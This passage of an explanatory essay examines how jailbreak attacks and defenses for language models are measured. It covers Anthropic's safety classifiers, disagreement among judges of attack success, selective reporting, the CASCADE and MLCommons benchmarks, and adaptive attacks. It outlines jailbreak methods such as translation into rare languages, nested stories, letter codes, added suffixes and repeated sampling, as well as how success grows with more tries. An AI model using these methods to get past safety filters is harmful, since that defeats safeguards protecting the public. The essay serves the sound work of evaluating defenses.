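The main test also judged complete answers, but in real use the filter cuts off an answer partway through. In a separate check of 10,000 answers, the team found 117 in which harmful information appeared before the cutoff. That is only 1.17% of attempts, but more than a quarter as large as the 4.4% success rate.

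### What the filters cost

Anthropic reported that the filters increased refusals by 0.38% and computing by 23.7%. The first figure is an absolute increase, as the paper's abstract specifies, and means about four more refusals for every 1,000 conversations. The second is a relative increase. The announcement omits the word "absolute", so a reader could take 0.38% to mean about four more refusals for every 1,000 that Claude already made.

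The team measured refusals on 5,000 conversations from ordinary users, so an increase of 0.38 percentage points is 19 conversations. Anthropic noted that the increase was not statistically significant, but the filters may still have caused extra refusals. If the team ran the same conversations with and without the filters, the evidence for an increase is stronger than the significance test suggests, because a filter can only add refusals. Treating the 19 as extra refusals gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points.

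Describing the benefit as "95%" and the added refusals as "0.38%" resembles mismatched framing. Readers can convert the benefit to absolute terms because Anthropic printed both success rates, but the text of the announcement doesn't include the starting refusal rate. The paper does give one for chemistry requests. Out of 1,000 from real users, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the filters blocked another 3.4%. This small absolute increase nearly doubled refusals. The filters also wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, compared with 1.5% in an easier set. The effect on chemists is therefore much larger than the average over all users suggests.

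The 23.7% estimates the filters' cost relative to that of the model they protect, based on Anthropic's prices and the average length of 1,000 exchanges. The same filters would add half that percentage to a model that cost twice as much to run. In its 2026 announcement, Anthropic put the added computing of its new filters at roughly 1%, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the newer one is for Claude Opus 4.0, a more expensive model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

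Most of the saving still appears to be real. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the new filters need 3.5% of the computing the previous generation needed, which would reduce the added computing from 23.7% to about 0.8%. The abstract gives a 40-fold reduction, but this is relative to an intermediate design that used more computing than the previous generation. Relative to the previous generation, the reduction is about 29-fold.

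### The "87% drop" in refusals

Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the new filters refused 0.05% of harmless queries, "an 87% drop from the original classifiers system". The arithmetic is right, since a drop from 0.38% to 0.05% is a relative reduction of 87% and an absolute reduction of 0.33 percentage points, but the two rates measure different things.

The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model in a sample of conversations, although *Constitutional Classifiers++* calls it a "refusal rate". The filters it measures covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new filters flagged in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. These filters also cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, in which a system normally runs on live traffic without affecting users.

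These differences could bias the comparison in either direction. Counting only the added refusals makes the old filters look better, because it excludes requests that Claude would have refused anyway. Counting whole conversations may make the old filters look worse, because one conversation can contain many queries.

The two papers contain several other refusal rates that Anthropic could have compared with 0.05%:

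| Earlier filters | Refusal rate | Relative change to 0.05% | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 method, covering all four kinds of weapon | 1.74% | 97% fall | −1.69 points |
| 2025 method, chemical weapons only (added refusals) | 0.38% | 87% fall | −0.33 points |
| Previous generation, as measured in the 2026 paper | 0.073% | 32% fall | −0.023 points |
| Two-stage design in the 2026 paper | 0.036% | 39% rise | +0.014 points |

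The 0.073% is the best match, because the 2026 paper compares it directly with the 0.05% as a share of production traffic. The comparison is still rough, since the systems guarded different models at different times. It gives a fall of about a third, or 23 fewer refusals per 100,000 queries. If the coding scheme for abstracts is applied to the announcement, the 87% drop counts as spin, whatever the motive, because it is larger than the drop in the paper's closest comparison. Anthropic did not simply pick the most flattering number available, since another baseline would have given a 97% drop.

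### Why several tries change the result

The success rates so far are all for single attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For the guarded model, *p* is 0.044, so the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.956^20, or about 59%.

| Independent tries | Unguarded model | Guarded model | Relative reduction |
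|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 4.4% | 95% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 20% | 80% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 59% | 41% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99% | 1% |

The filters are equally strong in every row. An attacker would need about 23 tries on average for a first success, up from just over one, and this 20-fold increase doesn't depend on how many tries the attacker is willing to make. But the relative reduction for a single try greatly overstates the protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

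Because tries are not independent, the true figure for 20 tries could be lower or higher than 59%. Uneven difficulty lowers it. If half of the requests never succeeded and the other half succeeded 8.8% of the time, the average would still be 4.4%, but only about 42% of requests would succeed within 20 tries. At the extreme, 4.4% of requests would always succeed and the rest never would, so 20 tries would work no better than one. Difficulty did vary in Anthropic's human red teaming, where four reports succeeded on the hardest of ten questions and more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. Resending a blocked prompt may also achieve little, and an operator may notice someone who repeatedly triggers the filters.

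The figure could be higher because attackers learn. The 4.4% is an average over many kinds of attack, and a sensible attacker would drop the kinds that fail and refine the ones that nearly work. In Anthropic's week-long public demo of the filters in February 2025, nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Participants had feedback from an automated grader, which a real attacker would lack, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. The late successes are consistent with learning, although more tries alone could have produced them.

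Repetition can also favor the defender when an attacker needs many correct answers instead of one. Sharma and colleagues modeled a novice who must complete 50 steps in a row. They assumed a 95% chance of completing each step with an unrestricted model. With the filters, that chance falls to about 77% under their assumptions, which are based on the results of their best red teamer. The chance of completing all 50 steps then falls from about 8% to about 0.0002%. They present this only as an illustration, since real steps are not independent and a novice can often recover from a mistake by asking again. In this example, the relative reduction is more than 99.99%, but the absolute reduction is less than 8 percentage points, because the novice would probably have failed without the filters too.

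## What is counted as a successful attack

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful, and judges apply different criteria. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for fake news, writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, and notes that the story is false. A judge that checks answers against a list of refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack because it finds none. A safety classifier's verdict depends on whether its categories of harm include misinformation. A person might decide that the joke couldn't plausibly hurt anyone.

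### Refusal, compliance and harm

The simplest judges check only whether the model refused. Wan and colleagues tested a widely used list of 37 refusal phrases, under which an attack counts as successful if the answer contains none of them. The list includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "never" and "is not", so a fully harmful answer counts as a refusal if it contains "never". The method also counts rambling, useless answers as successes when none of the phrases appear.

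Other judges check whether the model complied. The classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, looks for an unambiguous instance of the behavior the attacker asked for. A third kind of judge checks whether the text itself is harmful. OpenAI's moderation service does this without the request as input, so it sometimes flags refusals that mention bombs.

A model can comply without causing harm. Malicious code that doesn't run is of little use to a criminal, but it shows that the model's safety training failed. A developer testing that training has reason to count it as a successful attack, while someone estimating the danger to the public may not. When Wan's team labeled answers by hand, they counted steps toward building a weapon even if the steps wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. When one model agreed to a bomb-making request but then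 gave a recipe for a sauce, they scored the attack as a failure.

Any of these criteria can be reasonable, but many papers don't state one. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. They found no definition of harm in 23 papers (30.3%), and only five (6.6%) developed their own. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge model. Only three papers measured how useful the answers were. The review covers major-conference papers that describe their work as red teaming, so it leaves out industry reports and many jailbreak studies.

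### Eight judges and the same answers

Wan and colleagues then had eight judges score identical answers. They sent 520 harmful requests to two older open models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using two attacks. One attack, GCG, adds a computer-generated string of characters to the request. The other, refusal-direction ablation, changes the model's internal workings to suppress refusals. The first author labeled all 1,040 answers to the GCG attack, which gave these results for the human and five of the judges:

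| Judge | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal word list | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o with written criteria, yes or no | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

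The eight judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Both extremes are for Llama 3, where one judge counted about 10 successes and another about 40 among the same 520 answers. A judge can also misclassify many answers and still report a plausible total. The moderation service's overall rate of 5.6% is close to the annotator's 4.6%, but the service found only 13 of the 48 successes.

The HarmBench classifier rated Llama 2 as the weaker model and the moderation service rated Llama 3 as weaker, but the human labels showed little difference between them. The classifier missed 14 Llama 3 answers to requests for misinformation, and the moderation service flagged 32 apparent refusals. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between the models remained statistically significant only in the moderation service's results.

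The attack success rate also depends on the score at which an attack counts as successful. With one judge that rated harm from 1 to 5, counting every score of 3 or more gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s, as some papers do, gave 1.3%.

All eight judges rated refusal-direction ablation more successful than GCG, by 58 to 91 percentage points. Even a poor judge can detect a difference that large, but differences of a few points are much less reliable.

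The study's human labels come from one person, who wrote the criterion after a pilot round. Wan and colleagues treat these labels as a reference point rather than the truth. The requests were all in English and came from one dataset. There were only 48 successes, so a few disputed answers can noticeably change a rate. The team didn't test any defenses.

### Overstated attacks

Researchers who publish attacks can overclaim too, and a lenient judge makes this easy. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, observed that most jailbreak papers of the time claimed their attacks were highly effective, often with success rates near 100%. One paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time against GPT-4, and printed the start of what looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the full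 answers were mostly empty or incoherent.

They built a judge, StrongREJECT, that measures how useful an answer is to the attacker:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that doesn't refuse but contains nothing specific or convincing scores 0.

Paid labelers rated 1,361 answers from 0 to 1, with five people rating each answer. Compared with these ratings, refusal matching scored the answers 0.48 too high on average, and four other earlier judges scored them between 0.15 and 0.35 too high. StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier were each about 0.01 too high. Refusal matching's ranking of jailbreaks by their success against GPT-3.5 Turbo had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to rank the less useful jailbreaks higher.

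Souly and colleagues explain the gap by showing that jailbreaks often make a model less capable. They tested 37 jailbreaks on a model without safety training, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers. The success of many individual jailbreaks was therefore overstated, but a few did work well, and an attacker who tried all 37 and kept the best answer to each request would nearly always have earned a full score.

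### How good judges are now

*JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 90 jailbreak papers and found no consensus on how to judge success. The judges it tested agreed with human labels between 42% and 90% of the time.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, from September 2026, compares six newer judges on two sets of human-labeled answers. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with the human labels most often, on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. It wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of failed attacks as successes. StrongREJECT came second on both sets, with 89.5% and 93.0% agreement, followed by HarmBench.

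High agreement can still be misleading. Only 73 of the 330 answers in the second set are successes, so a judge that always answered "failed" would be right 78% of the time. The JailbreakBench judge was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the successes it counted were false. Its figures imply that it wrongly counted about 30 answers as successes and missed about 18 real ones. These errors partly cancel, giving an ASR of 26% instead of the true 22%.

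The researchers behind each of the two sets had also built one of the six judges. The JADES developers built the first set, but JADES also won on the other, which makes favoritism a less likely explanation. All the answers came from older models, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four judges, including HarmBench, were right only slightly more often than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. This is much worse than in the September comparison, probably mostly because the two used different answers. The paper uses only answers that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which excludes the plain refusals that are easy to judge. People rated just 1,437 of these 6,642 answers as harmful.

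Such false alarms build up when an attacker makes many tries. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, for example, keyword matching counts a request as broken if any of several answers lacks a refusal phrase. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, independently each time, then over 50 tries it would report a success for 92% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

### When two success rates can be compared

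Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that success rates often don't support the conclusions researchers draw from comparing them. The argument has four premises:

1. The claim that one system is safer than another goes beyond the attacks in the test, to other attacks of the same kind.
2. A measured ASR is therefore an estimate of something else: the probability that an attack succeeds, given a definition of success, a range of harmful requests and a set of conditions, such as the number of tries.
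3. Comparing two estimates is meaningful only if the probabilities behind them are comparable.
4. Each estimate must also be accurate, which requires requests that are really harmful and a judge that applies the definition correctly.

One jailbreak paper reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG, but it generated 392 answers per request with its own method and only one with GCG. With that many tries, even a weak attack can look strong. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, which no doctor would do. They also sent Llama 2 plain requests with no jailbreak, sampled 50 answers to each, and found at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

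The requests in that earlier study also illustrate the fourth premise. One was for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the companies' policies forbids. Nothing is wrong with answering it, but an answer raises the model's ASR.

A comparison that falls short of the fourth premise may still be informative, because Chouldechova and colleagues present comparable probabilities and accurate estimates as sufficient conditions, not necessary ones. Read strictly, the premise would rule out almost every comparison, since no judge is perfect. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) used four judges to score the same stored answers, and the success rates differed by a factor of two to four. The judges disagreed about code that had the structure of an attack without the harmful part. All four still found that adding a decoy image made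 an existing defense significantly stronger, though the size of the improvement depended on the judge.

### How judge error can flatter a defense

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of judge error. Let *p* be the true success rate. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR), or hit rate, is the share of real successes that it counts, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. On average,

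measured rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

In their example, half of the attacks on each of two systems truly succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These numbers imply that on one system the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, while on the other it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%. A judge's overall accuracy therefore doesn't show whether its error rates are the same on two systems. Luo and Han checked judges on answers from models with and without defenses, and the HarmBench judge agreed with people 82% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show whether the judge spotted harmful answers equally well with and without defenses.

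A defense can change a judge's error rates by changing how answers look. The table gives three invented cases.

| What the defense changes | True rate | Hit rate | False positive rate | Measured rate | True relative reduction | Measured relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of harmful answers | 40% → 20% | 90% → 90% | 5% → 5% | 39% → 22% | 50% | 44% |
| Number and style of harmful answers | 40% → 20% | 90% → 50% | 5% → 5% | 39% → 14% | 50% | 64% |
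| Useless answers become plain refusals | 10% → 10% | 90% → 90% | 30% → 10% | 36% → 18% | 0% | 50% |

When the judge's error rates stay the same, the defense looks slightly less effective than it is, because false positives remain after the real successes fall. In the second case, the defense halves the true rate, but the judge also misses half of the remaining harmful answers, so the measured reduction rises to 64%. In the third case, the defense stops no successful attacks. It only replaces rambling answers, which the judge had often counted as successes, with clear refusals, so a judge that overstates an attack's success can also overstate the defense's effect.

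Some evidence suggests that style affects judges this much, though the risk depends heavily on the judge. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 answers as stories while keeping their meaning, and human labels stayed the same. The share of harmful answers that the HarmBench judge missed rose from 12% to 36%, while Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, added fixed text before or after 600 answers and found that most of their eight judges barely changed their verdicts. Changing only the tone flipped at most 2.1% of verdicts.

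Even a large change in the judge's hit rate doesn't always make a defense look more effective than it is. In Eiras and colleagues' test, the story style also lowered the HarmBench judge's false positive rate, from 22% to 14%. If a defense cut true success from 40% to 20% and changed the judge's error rates in the same way, the measured rate would also fall by about half, from 48% to 24%.

A team that knows both error rates can solve the formula for *p*, but it needs the rates for answers from the defended model. In the second case in the table, a team that checked its judge only on the undefended model would assume a hit rate of 90% for both models. Its "corrected" success rate would fall from 40% without the defense to about 11% with it. That is a reduction of 74%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected reduction of 64%.

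## The choice of benchmark, baseline and number of attempts

Besides the judge, researchers who test a defense choose the requests and attacks, the undefended model to compare it with, the number of tries to allow and the drawbacks to measure. If they try several combinations and publish only the most flattering one, the defense can look more effective than it did in most of their tests, even if every number in the paper is correct.

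### Selective reporting in medicine

The closest medical parallel is outcome reporting bias. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register their primary outcome publicly before they enroll patients, so readers can compare the registered outcome with the one the paper reports.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, compared the registered and published primary outcomes of 389 trials. The two differed in 130 trials (33%). Most often, the authors had dropped the registered outcome or stopped labeling it as primary (66 trials), or had introduced a new one (40 trials). Trials with a change reported effects 16% larger on average than the others (95% confidence interval 4% to 27%). This fits the suspicion that authors switch to outcomes that look better. But the difference in effect size nearly disappeared when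 the team left out trials with more than two treatment groups, and the data can't show why authors made the changes.

*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pools 70 earlier articles and estimates that about a third of studies (29% to 37%) changed their primary outcome. Some of these changes may be harmless, since most of the articles didn't report whether the researchers had disclosed them. According to *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, authors are about three times as likely to report a statistically significant outcome as a nonsignificant one.

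Readers of defense papers seldom have a registered plan to check them against, but some evidence comes from the related field of defenses against *backdoors*, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, concludes that the usual tests may substantially overestimate how well these defenses work.

### Five choices open to a defense author

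Readers can see how much each choice matters when a study publishes results for many combinations of these choices. CASCADE, a September 2026 study by Luo and Han, does this for 19 attacks and 15 defenses. Luo and Han did not make the selections from their results that appear in the examples below.

A benchmark may include requests that a model is allowed to answer. Luo and Han found that even fairly new models answered a few plain requests from JBB-Behaviors, possibly because developers' current policies permit them. A filter that blocks those requests lowers the attack success rate (ASR) without preventing any harm. An author can also test only the topics that a filter handles well.

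The choice of attacks can matter even more. The table gives results for one filter, Llama Guard 3, which checked the answers of Vicuna, an open model from 2023.

| Attack | ASR without filter | ASR with filter | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions not to use refusal phrases | 94% | 4% | 96% |
| Fixed template from an earlier adaptive attack | 100% | 6% | 94% |
| Computer-generated text added to the request (DSN) | 93% | 13% | 86% |
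| Request rewritten by another model (ReNeLLM) | 91% | 39% | 57% |
| Request hidden in a series of harmless ones (SequentialBreak) | 100% | 97% | 3% |

An author who tested only the first three attacks could truthfully report an average reduction of 92%. For all five, the average is 67%.

A defense can lower the attack success rate (ASR) more on a model that is easier to attack. The most protective of the three combinations that Luo and Han recommend has two filters on requests, a protective prompt and three filters on answers. On Vicuna and GPT-3.5, it lowered the average ASR of the five attacks from 96% to 2.5%, or by about 93 percentage points. On the newer GPT-5.4-mini, with a different list of requests, the ASR fell from 28% to zero. Luo and Han chose the two older models partly because attacks work well on them, which makes defenses easier to compare. In pilot runs, attacks on the most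 advanced commercial models almost never succeeded. That choice makes sense for comparing defenses, but a customer with a newer model should not expect a 93-point improvement.

Relative reductions can make a small change look large when the starting rate is low. One combination cut the successes of an attack on GPT-5.4-mini from 4 requests in 200 to 1, a 75% reduction. The average reduction for that model gives this result the same weight as another attack's fall from 74% to zero.

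A defense's measured effect depends on the number of attempts allowed. In a test of the SequentialBreak attack on Vicuna, the WildGuard filter lowered the attack success rate from 52% to 16% in a single pass through the attack's three templates, a relative reduction of 70%. With 36 attempts per request, the filter lowered the rate from 100% to 65%, a relative reduction of 35%.

An author can also choose which side effect of a defense to report. On GPT-5.4-mini, the most protective recommended combination refused 7.6% of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, while a light combination of two filters refused 1.2%. But when another model rated the quality of ordinary answers, the protective combination raised the score by 1.4% and the light one lowered it by 6.3%. The developer of either combination could report only the measure on which that combination does better. Many researchers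 report no side effects. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* compares 28 earlier benchmarks and surveys and finds that 20 judged attacks by attack success rate alone.

### Eight attacks, three models and 50 requests

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues examined the same choices from the attacker's side in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026). They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench, an older benchmark. They scored the answers in three ways: with a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a larger model, Qwen3-30B, that followed StrongREJECT's written instructions.

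One attack translates each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, translates the answers back into English and keeps the best of the four. Across 150 pairs of request and model, it succeeded 144 times (96.0%) according to keyword matching, 94 times (62.7%) according to the classifier and 4 times (2.7%) according to Qwen3-30B. It ranked first among the eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under Qwen3-30B. When Nguyen and colleagues read the answers that a scoring model had selected for Vicuna, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. But Qwen3-30B was more lenient than the classifier on DeepInception, an attack that asks for a nested science-fiction story, giving it a success rate of 37.3% while the classifier gave it zero.

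The next experiment varied the number of attempts two attacks had against Vicuna, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. DeepInception first got one answer per request and succeeded on 32% of requests. A rewriting attack, which rephrases the request after each refusal, ran five searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. When DeepInception instead got five answers and rewriting got one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. Rewriting therefore went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind.

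Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 the 50 plain requests, with no jailbreak, 100 times each. They used the default randomness setting of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Every request got at least one answer that keyword matching counted as a success, so the attack success rate was 100%. The rate was 80% with the classifier as judge and 50% with Qwen3-30B. A rough check by hand, based on one author's judgment, gave about 42%. In the main experiment, where each plain request got a single answer, Llama 2's rate was zero with all three judges.

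Repeating requests unchanged on Llama 2 has produced very different success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues found that 83% of requests succeeded at least once in 50 tries, while Luo and Han found only 9% in 80 tries. Differences in requests, judges and sampling settings presumably explain most of the gap. Authors who cite a success rate for an undefended model therefore have a wide range to choose from.

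Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. They used three small open models and 50 requests, so they don't extend their findings to commercial systems, other languages or a wider range of harm. They never repeated a complete run to see how much the rates vary by chance, and they didn't check the accuracy of Qwen3-30B as a judge. That model also helped to write or steer the prompts in two of the attacks, so its judgments of those attacks aren't fully independent. The budget experiment changed both the number of searches and the number of answers for the rewriting attack, so it can't show which caused the drop. The study also didn't test any defenses.

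### One attack in many configurations

Most attacks have settings the attacker must choose, such as a template or the number of examples in the prompt. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue that researchers usually report only a few configurations and so misjudge the threat. They tested two attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, on 100 requests. In PAIR, an attacking model revises its prompt after each answer. In bijection learning, the attacker uses examples to teach the target model a letter code, then sends the request in that code.

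| Attack and model | Configurations | Average ASR | Best ASR | Requests broken by at least one configuration | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% | 19 points |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 18 points |
| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 19 points |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3 0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% | 33 points |
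| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 26 points |

Maple and colleagues recommend reporting the best, average and combined success rates, and listing the configurations tested. They consider the best rate useful, but it can understate what a capable attacker can do, because such an attacker can try several configurations, and these often succeed on different requests.

The gaps don't show that variety itself helps the attacker, because using 36 configurations also means making 36 attempts. With one round of PAIR on Mistral, the three templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one of them succeeded on 48%. Three independent attempts with those success rates would give 49%. A fair comparison would repeat the best configuration as many times, which the study did not do. The study also has no baseline of plain requests. It needs one for bijection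 learning, because the best configuration on all three models left all 26 letters unchanged, so the "code" was effectively plain text. Readers can't tell how much of Mistral's 81% came from the attack and how much the model would have answered without it.

### Consequences for defense claims

A defense evaluation that uses these attacks has the same problems. Suppose a new defense makes a model refuse every translated request. The author could truthfully report that the attack success rate, measured by keyword matching, fell from 96% to zero. But the defense would have had very little harm to prevent, since Qwen3-30B had classified only 4 of the 150 answers as both useful and harmful.

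Stopping one configuration may also achieve little. If a filter recognized only the best version of bijection learning on Mistral, that version's ASR would fall from 81% to zero, but an attacker who put two teaching examples in the prompt instead of one would still succeed on 80% of requests. To support a claim about the whole attack, the paper would need results for several configurations, separately and combined.

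Comparisons between defenses are just as unreliable when the number of attempts differs. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, DeepInception succeeded about twice as often with five answers as with one. If one team allows the attack a single answer and another allows five, the second team's defense may have a higher ASR even if it is the better defense.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend a matched baseline, comparing an attack that gets five tries with the plain request sent five times, as well as once. Luo and Han's results on Vicuna show why. A plain request succeeded about a third of the time on one try, but 98% of requests succeeded at least once in 80 tries. With the same budget, four attacks that use a language model to write the prompts reached only 70% to 91%. A defense that blocked all four would look impressive, but an attacker could do better than any of them by resending the plain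 request. On GPT-4o, 80 plain tries reached only 11%, while the four attacks reached 34% to 87%, so a defense that blocked them would stop attacks that work much better than resending the request.

### Two attempts at comparable tests

In CASCADE, every attacker controls a single prompt and sees only the model's answer. Similar attacks share a budget of 5 to 80 tries per request, and an attack with many variants gets fewer repeats of each. The budgets stay the same when a defense is added. Luo and Han also measure answer quality before security and drop the defenses that damage it most, so a defense can't score well by making the model useless.

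Under these conditions, four published protective prompts lowered the ASR by only 2% to 18% on average. Two of them, which a computer had optimized to resist jailbreaks, each lowered it by about 2%. The original papers may still be correct, since they tested other models and attacks, and any imperfect defense does worse against a large attack budget. Filters did much better. The most protective of the three recommended combinations lowered the ASR by a relative 97.4% on average, but it also reduced answer quality by 9.2% and added about two seconds per answer.

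Luo and Han picked their recommended combinations using the same tests that supplied these figures, which tends to make the chosen combinations look better than they are. They therefore retested the combinations on two newer models with 200 requests, few of which were in the first list. The most protective of the three still cut the ASR by 96% or more. But the retest used the same five attacks, which Luo and Han had selected for their success on undefended models, so it may have missed attacks that exploit a weakness in a particular defense. They say that choosing attacks to suit each defense could look like cherry-picking, and that testing every attack against every defense would cost too much.

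The other attempt, again with Maple as lead author, comes from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) compare models rather than defenses, but a defense team could use the same design. They send each of 264 requests to a model in plain form and again inside jailbreaks, and one set of judges scores all the answers. The *resilience gap* is the difference between the two rates of unsafe answers. Across eight open models and eleven attacks, the rate rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for jailbreaks, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

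This paired baseline stops a researcher from blaming the attack for answers that the model would have given anyway. MLCommons also limits the choice of models by ranking eligible ones by downloads in the previous month and taking at most one per company in each of two size classes. The mix of model sizes still affects the headline result. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies an average near zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models, from Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than in response to plain requests.

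The gap also depends on the requests. For violent crime, unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, but for sexual content they fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. The 1.56% is 3 unsafe answers out of 192. The requests aren't a random sample of each topic, because the team selected ones that most models refused and some answered unsafely.

The judges are the weakest part of the benchmark. In a check against human labels, they missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, the benchmark would have reported 37.9% of answers as unsafe even if all of them were safe. The reported rates are far lower, so the answers in the check must have been harder to judge than those in the main test. The judges' error rates in the main test are therefore unknown, and MLCommons itself warns against treating the reported rates as precise.

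### Tuning to a fixed benchmark

Developers can tune their systems to any standard test by training a model on the published prompts or adjusting its answers until they pass the published judge. The score will then improve without the model becoming safer against anything else. CASCADE is vulnerable to such tuning because its code and requests are public.

MLCommons keeps its attack prompts, the names of the attacks and the makeup of its judges secret so that developers can't train their models to the test. This helps only partly, because the plain requests come from a public practice set, which the consortium plans to replace with a private one, and all the attacks come from published or submitted work. A developer could score well without seeing the test by training a model to refuse anything that resembles a known jailbreak. The model might then also refuse harmless questions disguised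 in the same way, which the benchmark doesn't measure. Such training is one possible explanation for the three negative gaps, but the models may also have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judges may have misread the answers. MLCommons suggests that future work may test for refusals triggered by the disguise alone.

Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from rerunning the benchmark to see whether another reasonable choice of attacks would change the ranking. MLCommons does offer its records to authorized auditors, and one member organization had reviewed the attack code by the time of publication.

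## Adaptive attacks and the claim of robustness

A defense can pass every test on a fixed list and still fail against someone who studies it first. Researchers who break defenses often accuse the developers of overclaiming. Their argument has three premises:

1. The developers claim in their abstract that the defense is robust.
2. A robust defense holds against an attacker who knows how it works and adapts to it.
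3. The developers tried only static attacks, or adaptive attacks that were too weak.

If all three are true, the developers claimed more than their evidence supports, even if nobody ever breaks the defense. A later break doesn't prove that they overclaimed, since they may have described a weak test accurately.

### Broken defenses in image recognition

Security researchers have long assumed that an attacker knows the system's design, a principle that Nasr and colleagues trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military ciphers. Machine-learning researchers learned its importance from *adversarial examples*, pictures with changes that people barely notice but that cause an image classifier to mislabel them.

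*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR, a major conference, that were all claimed to be robust against attackers with full access to the model. Such attackers usually follow the *gradient*, a calculation of which small changes to an image will most increase the model's error. Seven of the defenses left the gradient missing, random or otherwise useless, so the usual attacks could no longer find the altered images that the models still mislabeled. Athalye and colleagues worked around this, for example by substituting an approximate gradient, and broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. Their attacks stayed within the limits that each original paper had set for the attacker.

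One defense held up well. Its developers had trained the model on new attacks generated throughout training, and it still labeled 47% of the altered pictures correctly, consistent with their claims.

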